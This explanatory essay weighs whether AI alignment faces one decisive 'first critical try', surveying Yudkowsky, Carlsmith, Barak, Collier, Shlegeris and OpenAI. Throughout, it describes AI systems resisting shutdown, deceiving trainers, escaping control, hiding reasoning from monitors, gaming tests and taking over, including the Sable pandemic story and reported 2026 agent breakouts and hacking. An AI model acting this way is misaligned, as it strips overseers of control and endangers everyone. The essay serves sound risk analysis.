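# The first critical try in AI alignment: will there be one decisive moment?

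## What "the first critical try" means, and what reading it as one moment assumes

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. An AI that pursues something else is misaligned. Much misalignment is merely annoying, as when a coding assistant that has to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests. People who worry about catastrophe are thinking of a system far more capable than any human, which plans far ahead and understands the world well enough to recognize how power would help it.

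Such a system would have some reason to seek power, because money, computers, influence and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear accidents. Contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goals would try to spread and would work against the people who wanted to contain it.

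In a later series of essays, Carlsmith lists milder forms of this behaviour, including resisting shut-down, misrepresenting abilities, manipulating the training process and escaping from the computers on which the AI runs. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems kill humanity or permanently remove its power to decide its future. He prefers the term "loss of control", because "takeover" suggests one coordinated effort. Many AIs with different goals could also escape human control separately, and end up with all the power while they fight among themselves.

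### Yudkowsky's statement of 2022

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, 43 points on why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind or better, to kill everyone. In item 3, he argues that humanity has to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, because a misaligned AI at that level would kill everyone and nobody would get to try again. He and Nate Soares later made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

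Item 3 gives five examples of an AI at a dangerous level. The first could design nanotechnology, machines on the scale of molecules, and has permission to build it. The second could also design it but has no permission, and could get onto the internet and pay somebody to combine the ingredients. The third could break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. The fourth could steer people as if they were machinery, and needs only a two-way channel to a human, such as a chat window. The fifth can't yet build nanotechnology or steer people this way, but could improve itself until it can.

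These are different abilities, and nothing guarantees that one system would acquire them all together. *AGI Ruin* also gives developers no way to measure which side of the line a system is on. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a point-by-point reappraisal on the forum LessWrong, accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill people if its makers failed to align it. But it objects that phrases such as "dangerous level of intelligence" are underspecified, even though most of the argument depends on them. The objection seems fair for item 3, but it is weaker against the more limited claim that a line exists somewhere.

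Yudkowsky's standard for success is low. He would accept an AI that carries out some huge engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He also doesn't think the problem is impossible to solve. He guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could build an aligned superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans at practically every mental task) in six months. But they can't get that knowledge in the usual way, by making mistakes and starting again. If everyone could go back four years each time an AI destroyed the world, he thinks people would work out within a century which ideas were any good.

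He adds a time limit. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, so a cautious leader can't just stop at weak systems. He thinks the deadline would threaten humanity even if developers had unlimited safe retries, and so would having only one try, even with unlimited time.

### The argument in two steps

In June 2024 Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, restated the thought more carefully. His version turns on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith quotes Bostrom's 2014 definition, under which the holder has enough of a lead, in technology and otherwise, for "complete world domination". For present purposes an AI has a DSA if an attempt at takeover would succeed. The argument then runs:

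1. At some point someone will build an AI with a DSA. If it chose to kill all humans and take over the world, it would win.
2. So at that point humanity needs the AI to be one that doesn't choose this, although it could.

The first critical try is the first time that step 1 is true. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to keep people safe from an AI. Option control limits what the AI is able to do, and motivation control shapes what it wants to do. Societies use both against theft, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. With a weak AI, developers can get the motives badly wrong and survive, because the AI can't do very much. Once an AI has a DSA, option control no longer works, and people's safety depends entirely on what the AI chooses to do.

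His essays of 2025 define this more broadly. Humanity enters a "global vulnerability condition" once its hold on power depends on AIs not choosing to seize it, on active efforts to restrict their options, or on some mix of the two. He interprets talk of the first critical try as the claim that humanity will at some point enter this condition, and he treats one AI with a DSA as the extreme case. Under this broader definition, the first critical try comes earlier. For example, a superintelligence held behind very good security might be able to win only if the security failed. Strictly, it has no DSA because it can't take over today, but humanity might already be unable to recover from a mistake about the security.

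In either version, the first critical try may go unnoticed, because the developers may run the first AI that could win while believing it is still too weak. Surviving that try would not end the danger, since a more powerful AI will probably follow. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), counts each later step into new danger as a separate try, with no more room for error than the first. He grants that a first success would be real evidence for the method, and that the AI that passed it safely could help with the next try.

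### How much the word "critical" carries

Carlsmith's 2024 essay also uses several small examples to make the phrase less mysterious. In one, someone buys a bottle of water and takes a sip, assuming that it contains no deadly poison. If the assumption is false, the drinker dies and learns nothing, so the sip is a first critical try. Nobody worries about it because the assumption is almost certainly true.

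The same goes when all of humanity is at stake. If a small, novel experiment near a supervolcano set off an eruption that caused human extinction, there would be no second experiment, but the evidence makes such an eruption extremely unlikely. An irrecoverable failure is only frightening if there is also some reason to think it reasonably likely, and Carlsmith thinks there might well be one for AI.

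The word "first" also matters less than it seems to. A person who never wants an upset stomach from bottled water has to avoid one with every bottle, because of what "never" means. Likewise, the hundredth run of an AI that could take over leaves as little room for failure as the first. The first run is special because nobody has yet seen such an AI pass up the chance to take over.

Humanity might avoid disaster without any feat of engineering, although the words "get it right" suggest that one is needed. Suppose the evidence about the volcano were less clear, and the scientist put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. That figure could reflect ignorance about the volcano, and every way of doing the experiment might be perfectly safe. Developers could be in the same position about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in order to gain power later. They might have no idea how to remove scheming,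 yet be safe because their training methods never produce it. Going ahead with a 10% chance of catastrophe would still be reckless.

People sometimes get difficult technical projects right the first time. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Engineers worked in settings where failure was less serious, and which were similar enough to the real thing for them to learn what they needed.

### Three claims that people run together

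Someone who says that alignment has to work on the first critical try may mean any of these, or all of them:

- Some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity.
- If that AI is misaligned and makes the attempt, nobody can undo the result.
- Little of what people learned from weaker AIs will apply to it.

The last assumption is about evidence, while the other two are about stakes, and it can be false even when they are both true. In the moon landing, for example, some crew had to be the first to land, and a crash would have been final for them. But Apollo 10 had rehearsed everything except the last part of the descent two months earlier, and most of what its crew and engineers learned carried over to the landing.

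Developers most want to know whether an AI with a real chance of taking over would turn it down, but they can't test this directly, because a failed test would be the catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". It follows from the stakes, but there may still be indirect evidence about what the AI would do. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had the chance. He says the challenge "might not be so difficult" on its own. In his account, it is hard with AI because testers may be unable to judge what the AI is doing, the AI may be actively deceiving them, and nobody can read its motives off its internal workings. Those are claims about AI systems, and each needs its own support.

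In item 3, Yudkowsky grants that people can collect "all sorts of information beforehand" from systems too weak to kill them. He argues later in the list, mostly in items 10 to 15, that this information will fall short. Those arguments rely on separate premises, for instance that some problems appear only at high levels of intelligence.

Two weeks after the list came out, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He first objects that Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything from experiments and failures before it. "I agree with the former but disagree with the latter", he writes. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures to study and standards for interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) that no method yet met. Christiano worries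 instead that companies can build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and that nothing forces them to solve it or shows them which of their small experiments resemble the real problem. He thinks this makes the institutional side of the problem vastly harder and the scientific side only somewhat harder.

The complaint is half right about item 3. The text does keep the two ideas apart, but Yudkowsky also says there that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to succeed on the first try. That can only be true if earlier lessons largely fail, because with good enough lessons, a first try at alignment would be about as lethal as a first try at landing on the moon.

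Developers can also learn from failures less serious than the critical one. An AI might be able to deceive its trainers to keep them from changing its goals, but be unable to escape, let alone take over. Developers who caught the deception would still be around to study how it happened.

### What turns the try into one moment

On the single-moment reading, the first critical try is one moment, when one system first becomes able to defeat humanity. It is a natural way to hear Yudkowsky, and the two-step argument, with its talk of "an AI", encourages it. But it goes further than the claim that some AI will be first. Any series that ends up above a line has a first member above the line, however gently it climbs, and that member may differ very little from the one before. To make the first AI that could win into a moment on which everything turns, one has to assume three more things:

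1. The ability to win belongs to one unified agent. If it belonged to a crowd of separate AIs, as it does in the other kinds of DSA that Carlsmith describes, the outcome would hang on many choices, and no single system's launch would be the try.
2. The ability arrives in a sudden jump. If the chance that a takeover would succeed crept up from 1% to 99% over dozens of systems, each of them would be a gamble, and no particular one would mark the change from safe to deadly.
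3. The agent has a unilateral DSA, meaning that it needs no help from other AIs and can overpower everyone else, rival AIs included. If the rest of the world could still stop it, its attempt would be a failure that people survived and learned from.

A person can reject all three and still expect a takeover. When Carlsmith estimated the risk in 2021, he did not treat a sudden or concentrated takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it) as essential. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

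## The case that there is one irrecoverable moment

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak highlights their claim that the "greatest and most central difficulty" in aligning a superintelligence is getting across the gap between "before" and "after".

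Until AI is capable enough to kill everyone, developers can watch an AI go wrong, work out why and fix it. After that, a bad enough failure leaves nobody to fix it. Yudkowsky, in a comment under Barak's post, sums up this second condition as "failure kills the observer". He adds that a gradual transition makes no difference, because what people learned before it still has to hold afterwards. He also complains that some readers keep mistaking this for a claim about sudden takeoffs or a single dominant AI.

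### What separates Before from After

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, one of the book's online resources, says the difference lies in the options an AI has. A weak AI has no realistic way to kill everyone and, if it reasons correctly, knows this, whereas a strong AI has a way and can see it. Developers can safely collect evidence only from AIs that lack this option, a difficulty Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

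This has been compared to making a co-worker the dictator of your country. You could first try him out as mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still beat him up and refuse him the job. If he behaves well there, you have learned little about whether he would send the army to intimidate parliament.

Developers might instead trick a weaker AI into believing that it could win, and train it to decline. One reply is that this only works on an AI dim enough to fall for it. An AI that has been told about a weapon is in a different position from an AI that has built one and understands it in detail. Researchers with a good enough theory of how AIs think could also try to predict what an AI would do with a real opportunity. But nobody could test the theory beforehand on an AI that really could win, and the AI's mind would probably change a great deal on the way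 to superintelligence.

The authors illustrate this with a hypothetical about Newton's physics. Aliens offer Earth great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who have just discovered Newton's laws have confirmed them in a thousand areas and want to go ahead. But the laws break down near the speed of light, and the only warnings are small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. A regulator would have to refuse the offer because of those anomalies, and the authors doubt that a real regulator could tell that refusing was right.

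The example shows that a theory can pass a huge number of tests and still fail outside their range, but not how often that happens. The authors grant that engineers with robust tools and strong theories sometimes get such things right the first time, but they think AI researchers have neither.

In their definition, "Before" ends when an AI can kill you or, "separately", when it can resist being aligned. These two thresholds could be years apart, and only the first is final for humanity. If an AI resisted retraining but its developers could still switch it off, they would have a serious problem but would live to study it.

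The book also compares companies approaching that line to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, where the ladder explodes and kills everyone, including people who never climbed. Nobody knows which rung is the top. A company that stops gives up a fivefold gain and is still in danger if a rival keeps climbing. In this analogy, the lower rungs do no damage, whereas critics such as Barak expect AI to cause smaller harms first, which would give companies some warning.

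### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book tells one story of how extinction could happen, in which a fictional company, Galvanic, trains a model named Sable. AI in Context, which made a film of the story, lists Sable's new features in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of 16,384 numbers instead of English. It also thinks better the more machines it runs on, which the book likens to 200,000 brains sharing their memories. Nobody at Galvanic knows in advance what abilities these features will produce.

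Galvanic has Sable work for sixteen hours on a set of mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that was still open when the book appeared. Sable thinks in strings of numbers, a hundred per second on each of 200,000 chips, and produces more than a trillion in total. If each string were worth one English word, a person thinking for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to think as much. During the run, Sable's way of thinking changes so much that a safeguard Galvanic had checked on earlier models fails, which is a small-scale example of the gap between Before and After.

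Sable has goals of its own by then, and it escapes Galvanic's control. It makes specialized, narrower versions of itself, including one for biomedicine, and causes a global pandemic in several waves. Humanity loses control of the world well before Sable becomes vastly superintelligent.

The authors deliberately held Sable back because they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The authors think it "entirely plausible" that Sable would then have reached superintelligence easily, and the story could have gone straight from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9. If an AI that can't improve itself much still wins, an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI, would make things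 worse but isn't needed for the AI to win.

They made Galvanic fairly careful for a similar reason. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* says that an easy victory over a careless company might have looked like cynicism about AI companies. AI in Context went further and dropped several of Sable's new features. In their version, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context thinks more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation.

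A story like this can show that its events are consistent with each other, but not that the outcome is likely. The authors more or less agree, and say their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book. The story also removes only one of the assumptions behind the single-moment reading. There is still one AI that matters, and much of its change happens during one sixteen-hour run, which is why critics say its abilities jump.

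### Three cases where nobody could go back

On 4 May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He was plainly exasperated that people had taken "we only get one shot" to mean that an AI would win instantly, or that nobody could learn anything from weaker systems. He says he meant neither. He suggests the name "Irretrievability Problem", hoping it will be harder to misread. He uses "curse" to mean a lasting feature of a project that makes it prone to Murphy's law, the adage that whatever can go wrong will. He explains the idea using two space probes and a war as examples.

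The first probe is Viking 1, which NASA launched to Mars in 1975. Nobody could repair it by hand there, so the engineers built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years on the surface, it received an update meant to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

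Yudkowsky argues that the radio link never made the lander accessible. Engineers could use it to repair many faults, but not a fault in the link itself. He compares the link to an aeroplane's wings, which hold the plane up without making it weightless. The natural counterpart for AI is a plan to retrain or switch off any system that misbehaves. That plan works for every failure except one that leaves the developers unable to retrain the system or switch it off. A repair channel can still be very useful, since NASA designed the lander to work for 90 days and it lasted longer.

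His second case, about testing, is Mars Observer, which cost $813 million and left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve had leaked fuel and oxidiser vapour, which built up in the feed lines during the weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

NASA had flown earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly. Serious people had also spent years thinking about what might go wrong. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of slow leaking without gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the preparation got the probe close to working, and that the mission would have failed much earlier without it.

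The third case is the Maginot Line, the chain of forts that France began building in 1929 to stop a German attack. The forts had underground railways and air conditioning, and Yudkowsky thinks they would have won easily in the First World War. They didn't cover the Ardennes forest. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for that, with enough air cover to keep French bombers away, and France fell with no chance to go back and extend the forts.

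He then imagines a French official who denies that the country has only one chance. There will be many clashes with German soldiers, the official says, and losing one won't lose the war. France has experience from the last war. The invasion will also be continuous, one battalion after another, so the army can learn as it goes. Much of this is true, but France still won't have time to learn the right lesson from the first battalion to come out of the forest and rebuild its defences before the next one arrives.

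Yudkowsky calls the official's mistake a fallacy of composition. A big undertaking can allow only one try even though most of its parts can be retried. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it usually gets one chance to succeed as a company before it runs out of money or staff. Everything France tried between the wars likewise amounted to a single try.

Of the three, this case is the most relevant to people who expect gradual progress, because it assumes they are right about that. The outcome depends on whether people can notice and correct a mistake faster than the damage grows. An invasion that took ten years would have been just as continuous, but France might well have rebuilt its defences in time.

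Yudkowsky chose three failures as his examples, but he says that space probes succeed more often than not. A reader commented on the post that both sides in a war get one shot, and that the German plan worked in 1940. Having one shot makes failure permanent but doesn't determine how likely it is.

For that, Yudkowsky relies on a second argument, about how little developers understand. He compares them to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but couldn't say why. An aerospace engineer asked to make a contagious virus that safely stops ageing would refuse, because biologists have no adequate theory of what the finished virus would look like. NASA starts from a design that should work for well-understood reasons, then uses careful procedures to deal with the surprises. He thinks AI developers have no such design, and that wise engineers in their position wouldn't try.

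This second argument is his main reason for thinking that we would fail if we had only one try. Someone who thinks that developers understand AI better than alchemists understood metals, or that alignment is easier than landing a probe on Mars, could accept everything he says about NASA and France and still be fairly hopeful.

### One system or one threshold?

The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires much less than the single-moment reading assumes. Max Harms, defending the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), quotes a passage in which thousands of superhuman AIs around the world wait for the day when a change of strategy would succeed militarily. *Part II*, the authors' index of answers about the book's story, says they included only one AI as smart as Sable, the story's central AI, "in part because it's realistic". But they also say it is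 a hard call whether a single dominant AI will emerge.

*Why did you pick this setup?* lists other ways the story could have begun, including a slower version with no breakthrough. In that version, AI improves gradually, spreads through the economy and works alone for longer and longer. It often does things that nobody quite intended, and people patch the problems as they appear. This mostly goes fine until "some Tuesday", when the world passes the point where coordinated AIs could cut humanity out if they tried.

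That version has many agents, no sudden jump, and no AI that could win alone, so the remaining threshold is in the state of the whole world. Yudkowsky's wording in *Irretrievability* shifts the same way, to a "quantity of machine capability around that can kill you". On that Tuesday, somebody may start one more copy of an AI that already runs in a million places. That copy would take the world over the threshold, but it would matter no more than any of the others.

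So the argument in its current form is about a single threshold beyond which a failure can't be undone. Sable is one way of crossing it. The crossing itself could be reversible. If the AIs made no move on Tuesday, people could switch some of them off on Wednesday and be back on the safe side, provided that the AIs let them.

This makes the argument harder to refute, but the decisive day now starts out like any other, so nobody can save up their caution for it. The threshold also depends on the AIs' ability to act together. A thousand AIs with different aims and no trust in one another might have enough combined strength to defeat humanity and still be unable to use it. The slower version therefore replaces the assumption of one agent with an assumption about coordination, which needs its own defence.

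It also becomes unclear which event is the first critical try. One commenter under the 2026 post, who expects people to hand AI safety work over to AIs, listed three candidates: the whole handover, the first point when the AIs could win if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, preferred the plural: "There will be critical tries." He thinks each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, for a limited number of rounds, until the catastrophe happens or people have AIs that can handle the rest. For illustration, ten rounds with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance of catastrophe overall. The total risk would be the same as in one moment with a 40% chance, but no single round would decide everything.

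Some of the authors' claims also depend less on a fast takeoff than others. A threshold can exist at any takeoff speed, but speed may matter more to their stronger claim that humanity would almost certainly fail at it. A commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the risk, objected that its overall case relies on very fast takeoff. The commenter said that three years of working with nearly human-level AIs would make it far more complicated to judge whether takeover was likely. The Maginot case also suggests that speed matters, since France lost partly because it ran out of time.

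*A Closer Look* responds to proposals for several superintelligences to keep each other in check by saying that such a scheme would itself have to work the first time. That is correct, but it is also true of any plan against a danger that would kill everyone.

### Whether every extinction risk is one-shot

A reader of the 2026 post asked whether there is any extinction risk that humanity would get more than one shot at. The reader's examples were an approaching asteroid, global warming that went on long enough to end agriculture, and genetically engineered people who turn out to be brilliant psychopaths and organise a genocide. Humanity can't recover from extinction, whatever the cause, so if that is all "one-shot" means, the term doesn't distinguish AI from other extinction risks.

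Yudkowsky accepted most of this, including the point about the asteroid. He thought warming was unlikely to kill everyone, though a runaway release of methane that turned Earth into another Venus would be irretrievable. Short of that, he described warming as an ongoing problem for the whole planet, with no way to return to an earlier state. He thought the engineered humans would be an easier problem than AI but could also allow only one try. On this account, AI is one of many dangers that allow only one try, so that can't be what makes it unusually hard.

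Another reader defined a critical try more narrowly, as one that is likely to prevent further tries. Launching a superintelligence qualifies, because it could stop people from ever launching another, for instance by killing them. A mission to stop an asteroid usually doesn't qualify. If the asteroid is far enough away, people can send a mission, see how it went and send a second one. They may have time for two missions, one or none, but that limit comes from the time left before impact, not from the missions themselves. Relying on a shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because people couldn't find out whether the shield worked until the asteroid hit it.

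This definition does separate AI from some other dangers. It works best for a story like Sable's, which has a clear launch, and less well for the Tuesday version. When AI spreads through the economy over many years, no single act is the try, and the situation looks more like Yudkowsky's description of warming. But misaligned AIs, unlike the climate, might behave well while people are measuring them and then change once people can no longer respond, as they do in the book's passage about thousands of AIs. If AIs would act that way, the measurements could look reassuring right up to that point. If AIs mostly misbehave as soon as they have the urge, gradual AI would be much more like warming, with damage that people can see growing.

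A third reader added that tries differ in how "firsty" they are, meaning how unlike all the earlier ones put together. On this view, a one-shot problem is a try that is both very new and likely to kill everyone, and several can come in a row. For example, humanity might use nuclear weapons to stop an asteroid it saw coming ten years ahead. A similar asteroid with six months' notice would be a new problem, because everything would have to happen much faster. One too big for all the world's weapons would be another new problem.

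The same reader thinks the first superhuman AI would be both lethal and very new, because many of the main difficulties of alignment would first appear there. But how new it would be depends on how much an AI just above the superhuman threshold differs from one just below it, and we can't infer that from the fact that failure would be final.

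## The case that gradual progress gives many chances

Critics answer Yudkowsky and Soares in two ways. Some argue that no single moment is decisive, because AI will improve step by step and each step gives people another chance. Others grant that AIs will one day be able to defeat humanity, but think so much will have changed by then that today's techniques are a poor guide to the outcome. Many critics make both arguments, but the second could be right even if the first is wrong.

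### From steady progress to many shots

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argues that people will get "more than one shot" if AI improves continuously, whether slowly or quickly. She worries about superintelligence herself, and her main complaint is about one step in the book's argument. The book says that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test" and concludes that we will fail, because people almost never succeed at a hard technical task without learning from their mistakes. Collier thinks this works only if today's AIs are so unlike a superintelligence that studying them can't teach us anything.

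Collier's evidence for continuity is that AI has improved along fairly predictable scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein. Collier replies that they have already spent plenty of time in that range.

Collier finds it remarkable that the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in its introduction and never defends the idea, since she thinks the book's policy depends on fast takeoff. That policy would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. She traces the ban to a belief that the danger will be a single AI that no other system can watch or counter.

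Her inference needs more support, since gradual progress can still pass a point of no return. If a man who can't swim wades too far into a lake with a gently sloping bottom, one of his many small steps will be the first from which he can't get back. The slope does give him some warning, because the water reaches his waist before his chin.

### Barak's objection to a binary picture

Barak expects that kind of warning. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he says his main disagreement with the book is that it treats as binary what he sees as a continuum. For example, the book contrasts AIs, which companies "grow", with ordinary machines, which engineers craft. Barak replies that Microsoft Windows has also grown, over decades, to tens of millions of lines of code. Nobody fully understands it, and people still discover security holes in it, but they can use and shape it.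 He also objects to the book's view that AI that helps with alignment research is either too weak to be much use or already too dangerous to trust.

Barak also sees no sharp line between human-level and superhuman AI. An AI that matches a person's exam score usually doesn't match that person at other work. Its skills are uneven, so they pass human level at different times. He thinks the same is true of the abilities needed for takeover. AIs would need several, such as hacking and making biological weapons, and will probably acquire them at different stages. They would also need a tendency to act covertly and resist correction. He expects any such tendency to change gradually from one model to the next, so people could see it well before superintelligence.

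In the comments, Barak describes what would have to happen for there to be no warning. AIs would work as interns, then as managers, then perhaps as the mayor of a town and the governor of a province. They would hide their intentions perfectly throughout, while still making mistakes at everything else, until someone put them in charge of the world. Barak thinks this is possible but very unlikely. If things end badly, he expects we will have "had many shots and missed them all".

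One reader compared the problem to a football team training for Game Day and asked whether Barak believed that day would ever come, meaning a time when AIs could succeed at a takeover. Barak answered that there is no single Game Day, because models are already deployed. But he agreed that a variety of AIs may one day be deeply embedded in our infrastructure. If they all suddenly turned malicious together, he said, the damage could be unlimited, "quite possibly up to an extinction level event".

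So Barak accepts a threshold, and it looks much like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's story about "some Tuesday". But he doubts that the AIs would reach it with bad intentions that nobody had been able to notice.

Events in 2026 support part of this and show the kind of shot that Barak has in mind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company let a few of its own staff use a model that works on one task for a long time. The model failed in new ways that tests before its release had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored access.

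Other failures that summer were less reassuring. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a public account only at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that things had been much worse than the company had implied. As Barak predicted, these failures were visible and far from fatal, but the public heard about them late. He had allowed for something like this when he said people might explain the warnings away.

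The steps may also be closer together than he expected. His example was an AI that matches a top human hacker of 2025, then a top hacking team, then the most capable states, with "non-trivial gaps" between them. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, by March 2026, six months after the book came out, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation state in its model Mythos. Progress could still have been continuous, but it didn't leave much time to learn from each step.

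### First try or last try?

Another objection is to the phrase itself. In June 2024 Tom Barnes published *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors from the charity adviser Founders Pledge. A reader disputed the claim that we have to get alignment right on the first try, and said it could mean two different things.

The claim that there will be only one critical try might mean that the first general AI will kill everyone if it is misaligned. This is probably false, because today's AIs are already fairly general and are far too weak to disempower anybody. Or the claim might mean that nobody can withdraw AI once people use it everywhere. That may be true, but it is also true of electricity and the internet, so it does little to support any particular policy on AI.

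One could defend the claim by defining the "first try" as the last system people build before they lose power. The reader replies that this would be better called a last try, since many general AIs would have come before it. AIs would also have done much of the research behind it, so it is unclear how much it would be humanity's try.

The point about the name works against anyone who uses "first AI" to mean the first general one. It doesn't affect the claim that some AI will be the first that could cause an irrecoverable disaster, however many weaker ones came before. That AI would be the last try only if it went wrong, because if it could take over but didn't, people would go on to build others. The point about who does the research is more important because it matters whatever name is used.

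### If the world has changed by then

Collier later said that a review by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, had helped her express a closely related point. Shlegeris notes that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between two claims. The cautious claim, to which he is quite sympathetic, is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's. The bolder claim, which is the book's title, leaves out the condition about techniques. He sees two ways to get from the cautious claim to the bolder one, and each needs what he calls a "tricky hypothesis".

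The simpler argument goes:

1. If someone built superintelligence with current techniques, in a world like today's, everyone would die.
2. Tricky hypothesis 1: the world will look very similar to today's when someone builds it.
3. So everyone will die.

The hypothesis could be true because superintelligence comes very soon, or because weaker AIs have hardly any effect on the world before it arrives. Shlegeris used to make this argument himself, but stopped when he changed his mind about how fast takeoff would be.

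Shlegeris thinks the authors rely on a different argument, because they don't claim to know when superintelligence will come or assert that weaker AIs will be unimportant. This argument starts from the same premise but allows that superintelligence might be decades away, that powerful AI might have been around for a while by then, and that researchers might be far more used to seeing AIs do harmful things that nobody intended. To reach the same conclusion, the authors need tricky hypothesis 2, that none of these differences changes the outcome. Shlegeris says they are confident of this but write almost nothing to support it.

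He rejects it because he thinks that the period before superintelligence will offer many opportunities to reduce the risk, and that most effort should go into using them. But he still finds it "pretty unclear" whether we will survive, partly because many of his reasons for hope require every company with a dangerous model to take competent precautions.

His distinction doesn't depend on whether there is a special moment. Even if there is a moment when one AI becomes able to defeat everyone, its developers might by then have reliable ways to read its reasoning, and thousands of well-tested weaker AIs to guard it. They would have one try, but with much better odds than a company that built the same AI today.

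If superintelligence is only a year or two away, the world will have less time to change, which makes tricky hypothesis 1 more plausible. But a lot can happen in a year if AIs are doing much of the work, which could include safety research.

### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI adopted the gradual view as company policy in 2025. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to think of AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

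The two pictures lead to opposite policies. If AGI comes in a single moment, all a company can do is practise for it by treating each system as more dangerous than it looks. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model it initially withheld because people might misuse it. If progress is continuous, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI therefore releases its models in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, and hopes this will also give society time to adapt. It says, however, that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

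In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI questions what "continuous" means and objects that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relies on assumptions OpenAI hasn't proved. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that because AI is improving exponentially, anyone who waits for visible effects, for fear of reacting too early, will inevitably react too late.

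OpenAI has become more worried, but it has not gone back to the idea of a single decisive moment. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) contrasted two schools of thought. One treats AI as a normal technology, to which society will have time to adapt. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread at a speed humanity has never seen, in which case OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation could do much. OpenAI also asked whether the whole field should slow down as AIs came closer to improving themselves.

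OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still defended the 2025 policy in April 2026. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he calls the fears about GPT-2 "misplaced" and iterative deployment one of the most important things OpenAI has worked out. He writes that society has to deal with each new level of ability in turn, and "that requires time". But he also expects periods when AI companies and governments will have to solve serious alignment problems before going any further.

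OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was much gloomier in September. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he expects the next few years to bring "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those of the previous three, from AIs that increasingly drive their own development. He reports that OpenAI is losing one of its main safety tools, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Newer models are better at thinking without writing anything down, and are getting better at manipulating their written reasoning. He believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

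Pachocki's essay supports both sides of the argument about a changed world. He wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which is the kind of help Shlegeris expects. But as models improve, a method that worked on weaker ones is becoming less effective, so the world could also change for the worse.

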